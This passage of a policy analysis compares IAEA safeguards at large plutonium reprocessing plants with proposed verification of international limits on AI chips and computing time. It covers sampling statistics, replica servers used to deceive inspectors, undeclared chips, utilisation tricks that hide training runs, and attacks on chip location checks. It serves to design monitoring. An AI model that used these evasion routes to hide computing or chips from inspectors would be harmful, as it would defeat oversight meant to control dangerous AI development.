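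Inspectors also checked that the plant matched its drawings, because a hidden pipe could bypass all these instruments. They scanned the inside of process cells with a laser so that they could recognise later alterations. But they could not verify every relevant feature, and checked the less important ones only at random. A large reprocessing plant has over 1,000 openings for pipes and cables in its radiation shielding. IAEA experts admitted to the Office of Technology Assessment that design checks could never completely rule out hidden features.

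During operation, inspectors can visit selected points at short notice, examine operating records and take samples. They can also check whether the waste contains the expected mix of elements such as neptunium and curium, because an unexpected mix might mean that the operator is not running the process as declared. With the on-site laboratory, they don't have to send every sample to Austria, a process that the Office said could take up to three months for preparation, transport and analysis. Ehinger and Johnson thought that, even with all this equipment, the most valuable resource was well-trained inspectors who were in the plant and understood what they saw.

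Euratom takes a simpler approach at the British and French plants. It treats the process area as a "black box" and concentrates on measuring what enters and leaves it, according to the *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards* (Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues, 2011).

### Why nobody can put a number on it

To calculate a detection probability for cameras and design checks, inspectors would need a list of every way to remove plutonium and the chance of detecting each one. The Office of Technology Assessment called the contribution of these measures "very difficult to quantify". It also argued that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them. Both points seem right, but the IAEA still has no agreed figure to compare with its 90% target.

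An average detection probability would not be much use either. Suppose a plant has ten possible routes for removing plutonium, and inspectors would catch a theft 95% of the time on nine of them but never on the tenth, a pipe they don't know about. If the state chose a route at random, inspectors would catch it about 86% of the time. But a state that had built the pipe would use it, so the guaranteed detection probability is zero. The value of the cameras therefore depends on how sure inspectors are that they have found every route.

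### Shared instruments

Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, Euratom and the IAEA met in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing) to discuss safeguards for plants like Rokkasho. They preferred independent instruments but expected that limited space and money would often force inspectors to share the operator's equipment. In their appendix, Ehinger and Johnson list 19 groups of safeguards equipment at Rokkasho. The IAEA shares 17 of them with the Japanese state, and five of those also with the operator.

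Sharing was expensive. Inspectors have to authenticate shared data, which means proving that it comes from the right instrument and that nobody has altered it. Most of the systems had few or no features for this, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. The IAEA dropped its plan to share one system for measuring waste drums because it could not justify the cost of authentication. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the agency to own and control the equipment.

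Sharing equipment with the state is also awkward when the purpose is to catch the state cheating. Officials who know what each instrument records could help the operator avoid detection. An operator who saw the inspectors' results early could adjust its own declaration to match. Lyman objects that the IAEA even has to share its laboratory with the operator, whereas Ehinger and Johnson say it shares the laboratory with the state's inspectors. The difference may not matter much if the state itself is behind the diversion.

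Lyman also cites members of the team that designed the system, who considered "open and full cooperation" the most important factor in its success. He infers that even the most sophisticated system would probably fail in a hostile state. This is a good reason not to assume that the Rokkasho approach would work in every country. If a state shut inspectors out, its hostility would be obvious, and the IAEA could take the matter to the UN Security Council. Late data, broken cameras and disputes over access would be harder to interpret, because they also happen at plants where no material is being diverted.

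### What it costs

In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment expected safeguards equipment for Rokkasho to cost tens of millions of dollars. The IAEA's worldwide safeguards budget was about $70 million a year. According to Lockwood and colleagues, Japan's two reprocessing plants could require up to 20% of the agency's total inspection effort when both were fully operating.

The standard safeguards agreement also limits how much time inspectors can spend at a plant. For a reprocessing plant, the maximum number of person-days a year is 30 times the square root of the annual throughput in kilograms of plutonium. At 800 kg, this allows about 850 person-days. At 6,400 kg, roughly Rokkasho's capacity, it allows 2,400, enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock with some time to spare. When throughput increases eightfold, systematic measurement error also increases eightfold, but the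 permitted inspection time increases less than threefold.

### Unannounced visits to enrichment plants

Centrifuge enrichment plants need a different approach because the main worry is that the centrifuges that produce low enriched uranium for reactors could also be used to produce high enriched uranium for weapons. In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of 1981–83, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan worked with the IAEA and Euratom on a common inspection method. David Swindle, a former technical adviser to the project, described the result in Physics and Society (1990).

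At plants with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (separative work measures enrichment effort), inspectors make between four and 12 unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. They are randomly sampling days instead of items. The operator has to let them in within two hours, which gives staff time to cover up commercial secrets but should not be long enough to remove the evidence of forbidden enrichment. Inspectors look for changes in the pipework and hold a detector against the main pipes to test whether the uranium inside is more than 20% enriched.

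The chance that at least one of $k$ random visits falls within a period of $t$ days is

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{t}{365}\right)^k$$

Cochran calculates that making one SQ of high enriched uranium from reactor fuel enriched to 4% takes 894 kg of separative work. Swindle estimates that the centrifuges take about a day to settle into producing it. The next table applies these figures to a 1,000-tonne plant, assuming that inspectors always recognise forbidden enrichment if they arrive during it. The table leaves out the time needed to alter the pipework.

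| Share of the plant misused | Days to make one SQ | Chance of detection, 4 visits a year | Chance of detection, 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4% | 12% |
| 1% | 34 | 32% | 69% |
| 0.25% | 132 | 83% | Over 99% |

At a centrifuge plant, unlike a reprocessing plant, an operator who goes slowly is more likely to be caught, because inspectors have more days on which they might visit. The visits are poor at catching a fast operation. Since 1995, inspectors have partly made up for this weakness by collecting particles from surfaces near the centrifuges. Some uranium nearly always escapes, and the particles remain after production stops, so a visit weeks later can still reveal what was produced. Miller, whose review of centrifuge plants Cochran quotes, considered this sampling a significant deterrent. It would not help if the operator secretly produced extra low enriched uranium,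 which could then supply a hidden enrichment plant elsewhere.

Surprise visits are much less useful against the diversion of plutonium. High enriched uranium should not be in a plant that makes only reactor fuel, so finding any is strong evidence of cheating. But a reprocessing plant normally holds large amounts of plutonium, so an inspector who arrives the day after someone removes 8 kg may see nothing unusual.

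Operators were also slow to accept the Hexapartite method. In early 1990, seven years after the project ended, Britain and Japan were only just introducing the pipe measurements, and the Dutch and German operators and governments were still studying them. Swindle blamed the delay on differences between plants and the operators' fear of losing sensitive technology.

### Is 8 kg a standard or a planning guide?

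Miller argued that it was reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria. According to Lyman, Miller wanted to keep international safeguards credible and to make states keep their own accounts strictly enough to deter theft by insiders. Large plutonium plants fail by this standard. Lyman had seen no report claiming that the IAEA could meet its goals at Rokkasho, and he thinks such plants should not operate without highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect any significant diversion in time. Cochran goes further and would bar states without nuclear weapons from having any reprocessing plant of pilot scale or larger.

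The experts who proposed the number in 1977 offered it for planning, which supports those who regard it as a guide. The standard safeguards agreement, which Cochran reprints, states the objective of safeguards without mentioning 8 kg or 90%. It requires the IAEA to report the MUF for each part of a plant, along with the limits of accuracy, and the agency can do this even if the limits are very wide. But the agreement also makes accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance" and describes containment and surveillance as complementary. This makes it hard to argue that cameras can simply replace a material balance that has almost no chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg.

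A planning guide can also become too easy to satisfy. Under the IAEA's 2001 glossary, inspectors fully attain their goal at a plant when they have met all the relevant criteria and resolved in time every anomaly of one SQ or more. The criteria are mostly tasks, such as checking records and taking samples. Inspectors could complete them all at a plant whose yearly balance had a 6% chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg.

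James Lovett, the former IAEA official, thought in 1990 that the criteria had drifted from the purpose of safeguards. Inspectors largely wrote the criteria themselves, based on what they could achieve with their resources, and revised them every year. When resources shrank, they lowered the standard. The agency still called safeguards effective in its annual report, so its governing board saw little reason to provide more money. Inspectors did not always meet even these criteria. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that they attained 81% of their goals at major facilities in 1990 and 69% in 1992.

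Lovett believed that safeguards at reprocessing plants were ineffective but could become effective. Part of Lovett's argument was that the public did not trust them. Public trust is a poor test of effectiveness, because better publicity could increase it without making a diversion easier to detect. Lovett's technical proposals were more persuasive: independent and redundant instruments, new technology that would reduce the need to enter radioactive areas, and near-real-time accountancy.

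Rokkasho has since adopted much of this programme, although many of its instruments are shared. Yet in 2009 Ehinger and Johnson wrote that the plant's throughput made it hard for current technology to meet the IAEA's detection goals. Lovett's optimism was reasonable about detecting sudden losses, but not slow ones.

Safeguards practitioners put more weight on the combination of measures. Shea and colleagues (1993) explain in *Safeguarding reprocessing plants* how design checks, surveillance and both kinds of accountancy support one another, and warn that large new plants will require "extensive effort". The Office of Technology Assessment quotes them as conceding that the "technical credibility" of safeguards at reprocessing plants needed improvement, even though the known problems had not prevented inspectors from meeting their goals.

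The Office proposed a sensible test. If accountancy could not detect the loss of one SQ at a large plant, the IAEA should show that its other methods could do so with high confidence, or else admit that it could not safeguard the plant to the same standard as smaller ones. This test gives inspectors credit for everything they do, but puts the burden of proof on them. As of 1995, the agency had neither shown that its other methods could meet this standard nor considered that they might not. Ehinger and Johnson's review, written 14 years later, gives no detection probability for Rokkasho's combined system.

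### Would a small risk of detection deter a state?

The safeguards agreement also aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", and a state might be deterred even if it would probably escape detection. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a loss equal to one sigma-MUF still has a 26% chance of triggering an alarm, and a loss of twice that has a 64% chance. Few governments would be comfortable with such odds. But in Miller's calculation for Rokkasho, a loss of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6.2%.

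How much this deters a state depends on what it stands to lose. If every alarm led to punishment, a 6.2% risk would deter diversion only if the penalty were at least 15 times the gain. But an honest state would already run a 5% risk of the same punishment from false alarms. Diverting the plutonium adds only 1.2 percentage points to that risk, so the penalty would have to be about 78 times the gain. The real figure is probably in between, because an investigation should clear an honest state more often than a guilty one.

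Other measures could change this a lot. If cameras and process monitoring independently had a 30% chance of revealing the diversion, the total chance of detection would be about 34%, and a penalty of about twice the gain would be enough to deter it. The 30% is a made-up figure, and nobody knows the true one. Deterrence at a very large plant therefore depends almost entirely on the measures that are hardest to evaluate. A state that doesn't know what the cameras would reveal may decide not to risk it. But at Rokkasho the state shares most of the equipment with the inspectors, so it would know more about what the equipment can reveal than an outsider would.

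Another argument is that few states would divert material from a declared plant to build a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that India, Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa all used undeclared facilities to produce material for weapons. It concludes that finding such facilities is probably more important than verifying with very high confidence that not one bomb's worth has left a declared plant. This is a good reason to spend a limited budget on finding undeclared facilities, but a weaker reason to think safeguards at a large reprocessing plant are adequate, because in 1995 no plant of Rokkasho's size was under full IAEA safeguards. The Office also warns that diversion from declared plants would become more attractive if safeguards there deteriorated.

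### More plants, same targets

The IAEA still uses its detection goals, as its 2025 letter to Iran showed, but it may allow more time for detection in states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. The reasoning is that a state without secret facilities would need longer to turn diverted plutonium into a weapon. Lyman worries that this distracts from improving accountancy, and points out that the agency's head of safeguards has conceded that inspectors cannot be sure of finding every undeclared activity.

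At the 2010 meeting that Lockwood and colleagues describe, specialists considered possible new reprocessing plants in Japan, India, the United States and China. Inspecting them as intensively as the existing Japanese plants would have far exceeded the IAEA's resources. The specialists recommended planning for safeguards before construction. Designers could avoid long pipes, where unmeasured plutonium collects, and install permanent equipment for recalibrating tanks. Operators could move solution in batches where possible, which would make it easier to tell how much was in each part of the plant at a given moment.

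These changes would make inspections cheaper and probably more accurate, but they would not remove the systematic error that grows with throughput. Smaller plants would each have less of this error, but the state could still divert a little from several of them. Another proposal is to put reprocessing plants under international control, so that no single state runs them. The Office of Technology Assessment expected strong objections from states without nuclear weapons and thought such a system would take many years to create, if it was possible at all.

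## Which of these failures would recur in a very large inventory of AI chips?

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. US export controls restrict where the most powerful ones may go, and several proposed international agreements would make states declare their chips and open them to inspection. Chip inspectors would have one advantage over inspectors at Rokkasho, because chips are discrete objects that can carry serial numbers. A data centre is therefore an item facility, and the size of its inventory alone doesn't make sampling inadequate. The nuclear problems would recur in the records of where the chips are, and above all in the computing time they supply.

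The calculations in this comparison are original unless a sentence names a source. They apply nuclear safeguards methods to hypothetical chip inventories.

### Checking a million chips

Suppose a country declares one million chips, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. The sample-size formula gives about 300 checks if 10,000 chips are missing, 29,500 if 100 are missing, and 312,000 if a single eight-chip server is missing.

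There is a simple rule behind these numbers. If $d$ of $N$ chips are missing, $n$ random checks will turn up $nd/N$ gaps on average, and the chance of finding none is about $e^{-nd/N}$. Since $e^{-3}$ is 5%, inspectors need enough checks to expect three gaps:

$$n \approx \frac{3N}{d}$$

Only the missing share matters. Finding a 1% loss takes about 300 checks whether the country has 100,000 chips or a million. (The rule overstates the work when $d$ is very small. For one server it gives 375,000.)

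States have not agreed on how many missing chips inspectors should be able to detect, so chips have no equivalent of the significant quantity, and the proposals differ enormously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the field uses as its unit of computing capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s about two years. The 16-chip limit therefore depends partly on how long a cheat would need, much as the nuclear timeliness goals do.

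*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other proposed limits, in operations per second. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ and impose a ban above 10¹⁹, while Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s, each of which can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Chips missing | What that number could represent | Checks needed among a million |
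|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Aguirre's ban | 30 |
| 10,000 | Miotti's ban | 300 |
| 1,000 | Aguirre's licence | 3,000 |
| 100 | Miotti's licence | 29,500 |
| 17 | Smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor | 162,000 |
| 8 | One server | 312,000 |

The last row understates the work. A random sample of 312,000 chips would be spread over 95% of the country's 125,000 servers, and inspectors would have to open every one of those servers.

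The quantity of missing chips that inspectors must be able to detect will also change. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1977, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous AI system. An inspectorate that started with 300 checks might need 3,000 a few years later to give the same protection.

### Fake chips

A plutonium plant's operator can take 1.6 g, or 0.08%, from every can, leaving each shortfall too small to measure. A loss of chips can't be spread this way because each chip has to be taken whole. The nearest equivalent is to take a chip and leave a convincing fake in its place.

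Smugglers may already have used replicas to hide missing AI servers from inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

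If inspectors recognise only a share $q$ of the fakes they look at, the sample must be about $3N/(dq)$. With 10,000 fakes among a million chips, inspectors who spot one in ten need 3,000 checks instead of 300. If they can't recognise any fakes, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that equipment works and to look for tampered labels. A slower but stronger test is cryptographic attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it. Inspectors could reserve this test for a subsample, as they do with laboratory analysis of plutonium.

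### Travelling to many sites

A random sample of 300 chips may send inspectors to hundreds of buildings. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly across 1,000 sites. The sample would take inspectors to about 259 of them. They could travel less by choosing 20 sites and checking 15 chips at each, which works if the 10,000 missing chips came evenly from all the sites. But a state that anticipated this plan could empty ten sites completely, and inspectors would then have only an 18% chance of visiting at least one of those ten. To get back to 95%, they would have to visit 259 sites, about as many as the random sample requires.

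Small diversions are harder to detect, and the chance of finding one depends on how the missing chips are spread across sites. If 100 sites are each missing one chip, inspectors who count everything at 30 sites have a 95% chance of finding at least one loss. If all 100 chips came from one site, the same plan would find the loss 3% of the time. A random sample of 29,500 chips covers both cases, but inspectors would have to visit every site in the country and get access to each.

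The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this by making states concentrate their chips in few enough places for monitoring to be feasible. Inspectors might, for example, be able to reach every large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. They could also ask for further consolidation.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest instead sending each owner a list of randomly chosen serial numbers and allowing 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. They argue that this would add little work for data centres, which already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year, equivalent to 4,500 a year in an inventory of a million. At that rate, 300 requests a year would be a small addition,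 but 29,500 would be more than six times the number of replacements. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

### When the register is wrong

Inspectors need a register of where each chip should be. Suppose 0.5% of the entries in a million-chip register are wrong because of typing mistakes or unrecorded repairs and moves. Inspectors would then fail to find 5,000 chips in their recorded places even if nobody had taken any, just as a nuclear plant can have material unaccounted for (MUF) when none has been stolen.

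An inspector who checked 300 chips in this honest inventory would have a 78% chance of finding at least one missing, so one missing chip could not justify an alarm. If the alarm required four missing chips, false alarms would fall to about 7%, but the chance of detecting 10,000 diverted chips would fall from 95% to 66%. A larger sample solves the problem here because the diversion is twice as large as the error. With 1,000 checks and an alarm at ten missing chips, the chance of detection is 93% and the chance of a false alarm is 3%.

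If 100 chips were diverted, a sample of 29,500 would turn up about three of them, along with about 148 innocent errors, give or take 12. If inspectors only counted the discrepancies and allowed a 5% false-alarm probability, they would detect the diversion 8% of the time. That is hardly better than the chance of detecting 8 kg of missing plutonium in a yearly balance at a large reprocessing plant.

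But chip inspectors, unlike plutonium inspectors, can trace each gap to a serial number, ask the owner where that chip is, and then inspect it. Following up 151 gaps is tedious but possible, and if inspectors can confirm an explanation for every honest error, the chance of detection returns to 95%. The hardest claim to check would be that a chip broke and was scrapped. An operator could use this excuse just as a fuel plant's operator could blame holdup for missing material. The draft treaty therefore counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

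The gap between a company's chip imports and its inventory can be large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives an example in *Diversion and resale* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is 37% of the imports. Epoch's calculations still allow for the possibility that none of these chips were diverted to China.

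### A population that keeps moving

Chips move, as plutonium does in a running plant, though far more slowly. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a million-chip inventory would have about 1,100 replacements in 90 days, the longest the draft treaty allows between register updates. A list that was perfect on the first day could therefore have about 1,100 out-of-date entries by the next update, 11 times the 100 missing chips that inspectors were looking for. The rate is only a rough guide because it is based on about five replacements a year among 1,056 chips, and it leaves out resales and moves between data centres.

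New shipments matter much more. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,700 a day. If each chip took two weeks to get from the factory to its data centre, about 120,000 chips from this supplier alone would be in transit at any time, like the solution in a plant's pipes.

Serial numbers prevent the shuffling that is possible between tanks, provided inspectors read them and don't merely count chips. A chip recorded in one building in the morning then can't pass for a different chip elsewhere in the afternoon. Inspectors can also choose a cutoff time, seal crates in transit and check them on arrival. The draft treaty would forbid states from rotating small stocks of unmonitored chips among sites to avoid inspection. It would also require 14 days' notice of any transfer, and approval before the chips leave.

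Existing US rules fall well short of this. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has records of what companies shipped but generally not of what they still hold. Its recordkeeping rules require inventory logs only from certain pre-approved foreign data centres, which also report twice a year. At other sites, inspectors may have no current list to sample from.

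### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling from a state's declared list of chips cannot reveal any that are missing from it. Inspectors could find every one of a million declared chips and still not know about another 100,000 in an undeclared building. The IAEA has the same problem with undeclared nuclear facilities.

One way to look for undeclared chips is to subtract the number that owners declare from the number that manufacturers have sold. This requires very accurate sales figures, which outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue from each type of chip by a likely price. For the Blackwell generation, this gave 2.54 million chips up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive said 3 million. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it gave 4.3 million against the company's 4 million. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the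 costs of AI chip production*, the estimate for the older A100 chip in early 2022 is 148,000, with a 90% range from 113,000 to 191,000.

These estimates are good enough for studying the industry, but too uncertain for safeguards. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, give a world total of 20.2 million AI chips. An error of 15%, as in the Blackwell estimate, would be 3 million chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and had identified the buildings that housed about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others are traceable, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

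Some undeclared chips certainly exist, because smugglers have been moving them to China. Epoch AI estimates that the total smuggled through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate in physical chips is 466,000. Epoch used two methods to estimate the total in H100-equivalents. The first started with the almost 300,000 that indictments and press investigations described as leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000.

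The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of it, with 25% as the central figure, partly by analogy with tax evasion. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent, because both draw on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Even the low end of Epoch's range would be enough for 18,000 clusters of 16 H100s.

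Inspectors could instead look for the data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the building. In the one test they cite, a classifier found every data centre above that power and missed all four below it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if their owner deliberately hid them.

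A state could also link many small sites and train a model across them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that this needs more chips in total than a single cluster would, so a register covering most of the world's chips would make it hard to assemble enough. That is a reason to start the register at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track every new chip from production. Chips sold before tracking began would remain the problem.

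### Computing time is the bulk material

Even a complete register shows only where the chips are. An agreement that limited the training of AI models would also have to control what the chips do, and a chip can be used for forbidden work without leaving its rack. The chip's owner may not know what that work is, since most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI.

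Computing time is much like plutonium in solution. It has no serial numbers, it flows continuously, and many users' work passes through the same machines. Inspectors have to measure it, and they could close a balance for it by subtracting declared work and idle time from all the work the chips could have done.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for a year, and inspectors can account for their work to within 5%. The unexplained part could be as much as 5,000 chip-years. An H100 that achieves about 40% of its maximum speed performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and a year has about 3.2×10⁷ seconds, so

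$$5{,}000 \times 3.2\times10^{7} \times 4\times10^{14} \approx 6\times10^{25}\text{ operations}$$

The 5% is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measured error.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on the developers of such models. The unexplained computing in the example is six times that threshold, about 60 times the limit in the draft treaty, and about an eighth of the 5×10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025.

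The next table shows how often inspectors would notice a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations if the 5% is a standard deviation, like sigma-MUF, and the false-alarm probability is also 5%.

| Chips in use for a year | Total operations | Measurement error (operations) | Chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3×10²⁵ | 6×10²³ | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 1.3×10²⁶ | 6×10²⁴ | 48% |
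| 100,000 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 6×10²⁵ | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3×10²⁸ | 6×10²⁶ | 5% |

Large reprocessing plants have the same throughput problem. For a 95% chance of detection at 100,000 chips, the error would have to be below 0.25%. Closing the balance every week wouldn't help much if the operator took the same small share each week, and the same is true of a protracted loss of plutonium.

The calculation assumes that the error is systematic. If each of the 12,500 servers had its own independent error of 5%, the errors would average out to less than 0.05% for the whole data centre. But the most troublesome errors affect every server in the same way, because they come from assumptions about how efficiently the chips run.

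*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several authors from the RAND research institute, explains why this is hard to determine. A chip's utilisation, the share of its maximum speed that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%, and no simple measurement reveals it. Power consumption is only a rough guide, since it also depends on the type of calculation, the traffic to memory and the cooling. Some programs also repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so a chip can perform more operations than the declared work requires.

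One of their solutions is to count the hours that chips are active and compare them with the hours the declared work would need if it ran efficiently. Suppose inspectors assume a utilisation of 40%, but the operator has secretly reached 50%. The operator can then finish the declared work in 80% of the time and use the rest for something else. With 100,000 chips, the remaining time would allow about 3×10²⁶ operations a year, five times the amount in the first example. If inspectors assume 50% to be safe, an honest operator who reaches only 40% will be unable to explain a fifth of its computing time. Setting a MUF threshold involves the same trade-off between missed cheating and false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators run their chips more efficiently, which would narrow the gap.

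Another of their solutions is to match each server's power use and other physical signals with the work its operator declares, but the same signals may fit several kinds of work. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first could have done either 100 operations of type A or 200 of type B, and the second either 200 of type A or 100 of type B. An operator who did 200 on each could claim 100 on each and hide half of the total. Inspectors could respond by rejecting any combination of claims that implies such inefficient use of the servers.

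In one respect, computing time is harder to account for than plutonium. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, it is still missing at the next inventory. An hour of computing leaves no stock to measure, whether the chip spent it on permitted work, forbidden work or nothing. Inspectors who arrive a month later can learn how the chip was used only if something recorded it at the time.

### What continuous accounting would need

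Occasional visits can therefore verify the chips but not how they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An equivalent of near-real-time accountancy would need a register updated at every transfer, frequent location checks, and records of what the chips compute.

The register needs the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting chips by their unique identifiers and checking for undeclared ones by comparing a data centre's power draw with what its declared chips should use. The power comparison is coarse at large sites. If 100,000 H100s draw 100 megawatts, another 5,000 would add 5 megawatts, which would be hard to distinguish from a 5% error in the expected figure. Getting states and companies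 to report transfers promptly and accurately is harder than the technical work, and nobody has yet tried this for chips on a world scale.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, so another chip can't answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 200 km from the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location verification on exported chips.

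With such a system, inspectors could check all million chips every day instead of sampling them. But the chips have to be running and connected, so the method can't track them through shipping and storage. If 0.1% of the chips were switched off for ordinary reasons on a given day, 1,000 wouldn't respond, and 100 stolen chips could go unnoticed among them until they had been unresponsive for suspiciously long. Avellar and Grunewald also describe possible attacks. An owner could delay replies to obscure a chip's location, or use unusually fast connections to make it seem closer to a server than it is. An attacker who took over the servers could falsify the times.

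Usage records are the most ambitious part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining reports from the chips themselves with cloud companies' logs, linked to customers' identities. Much of that evidence would come from the party being inspected. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. Devices on the data centre's cables would record the traffic and give inspectors a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick records at random, and a secure facility would rerun the work and report only whether the results matched the records.

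This would let inspectors sample computing time again. Suppose a secret run of 10²⁵ operations accounts for 0.8% of the work at the 100,000-chip data centre, and the operator disguises it as permitted work in records of equal size. If a rerun always exposes a false record, inspectors need to check about 380 records for a 95% chance of finding one. The yearly balance, with its 5% error, gave them a 7% chance of detecting the run.

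The gain depends on the records being complete and on honest work always matching its record when inspectors rerun it. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest record in a million failed to match, there would be a few false alarms every day. Any mismatch could come from a hardware fault, a software error or an attempt to cheat, and states would have to agree in advance on how to find out which. Cankaya leaves the significant quantity open, asking readers what scale of secret computing would matter.

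Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a more detailed design for one part of this system, a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and hash everything that passes through. The device wouldn't stop a secret training run, but it should make it hard to send the finished model out by cable without leaving evidence. Guards would have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their paper doesn't report results from a working device, and it leaves the rerunning of work and the search for undeclared chips to others.

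Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect operators could get around monitoring devices on or near the chips until much more research and testing is done. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, although nobody knows how often they would reveal a violation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that rules on computation in data centres are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.
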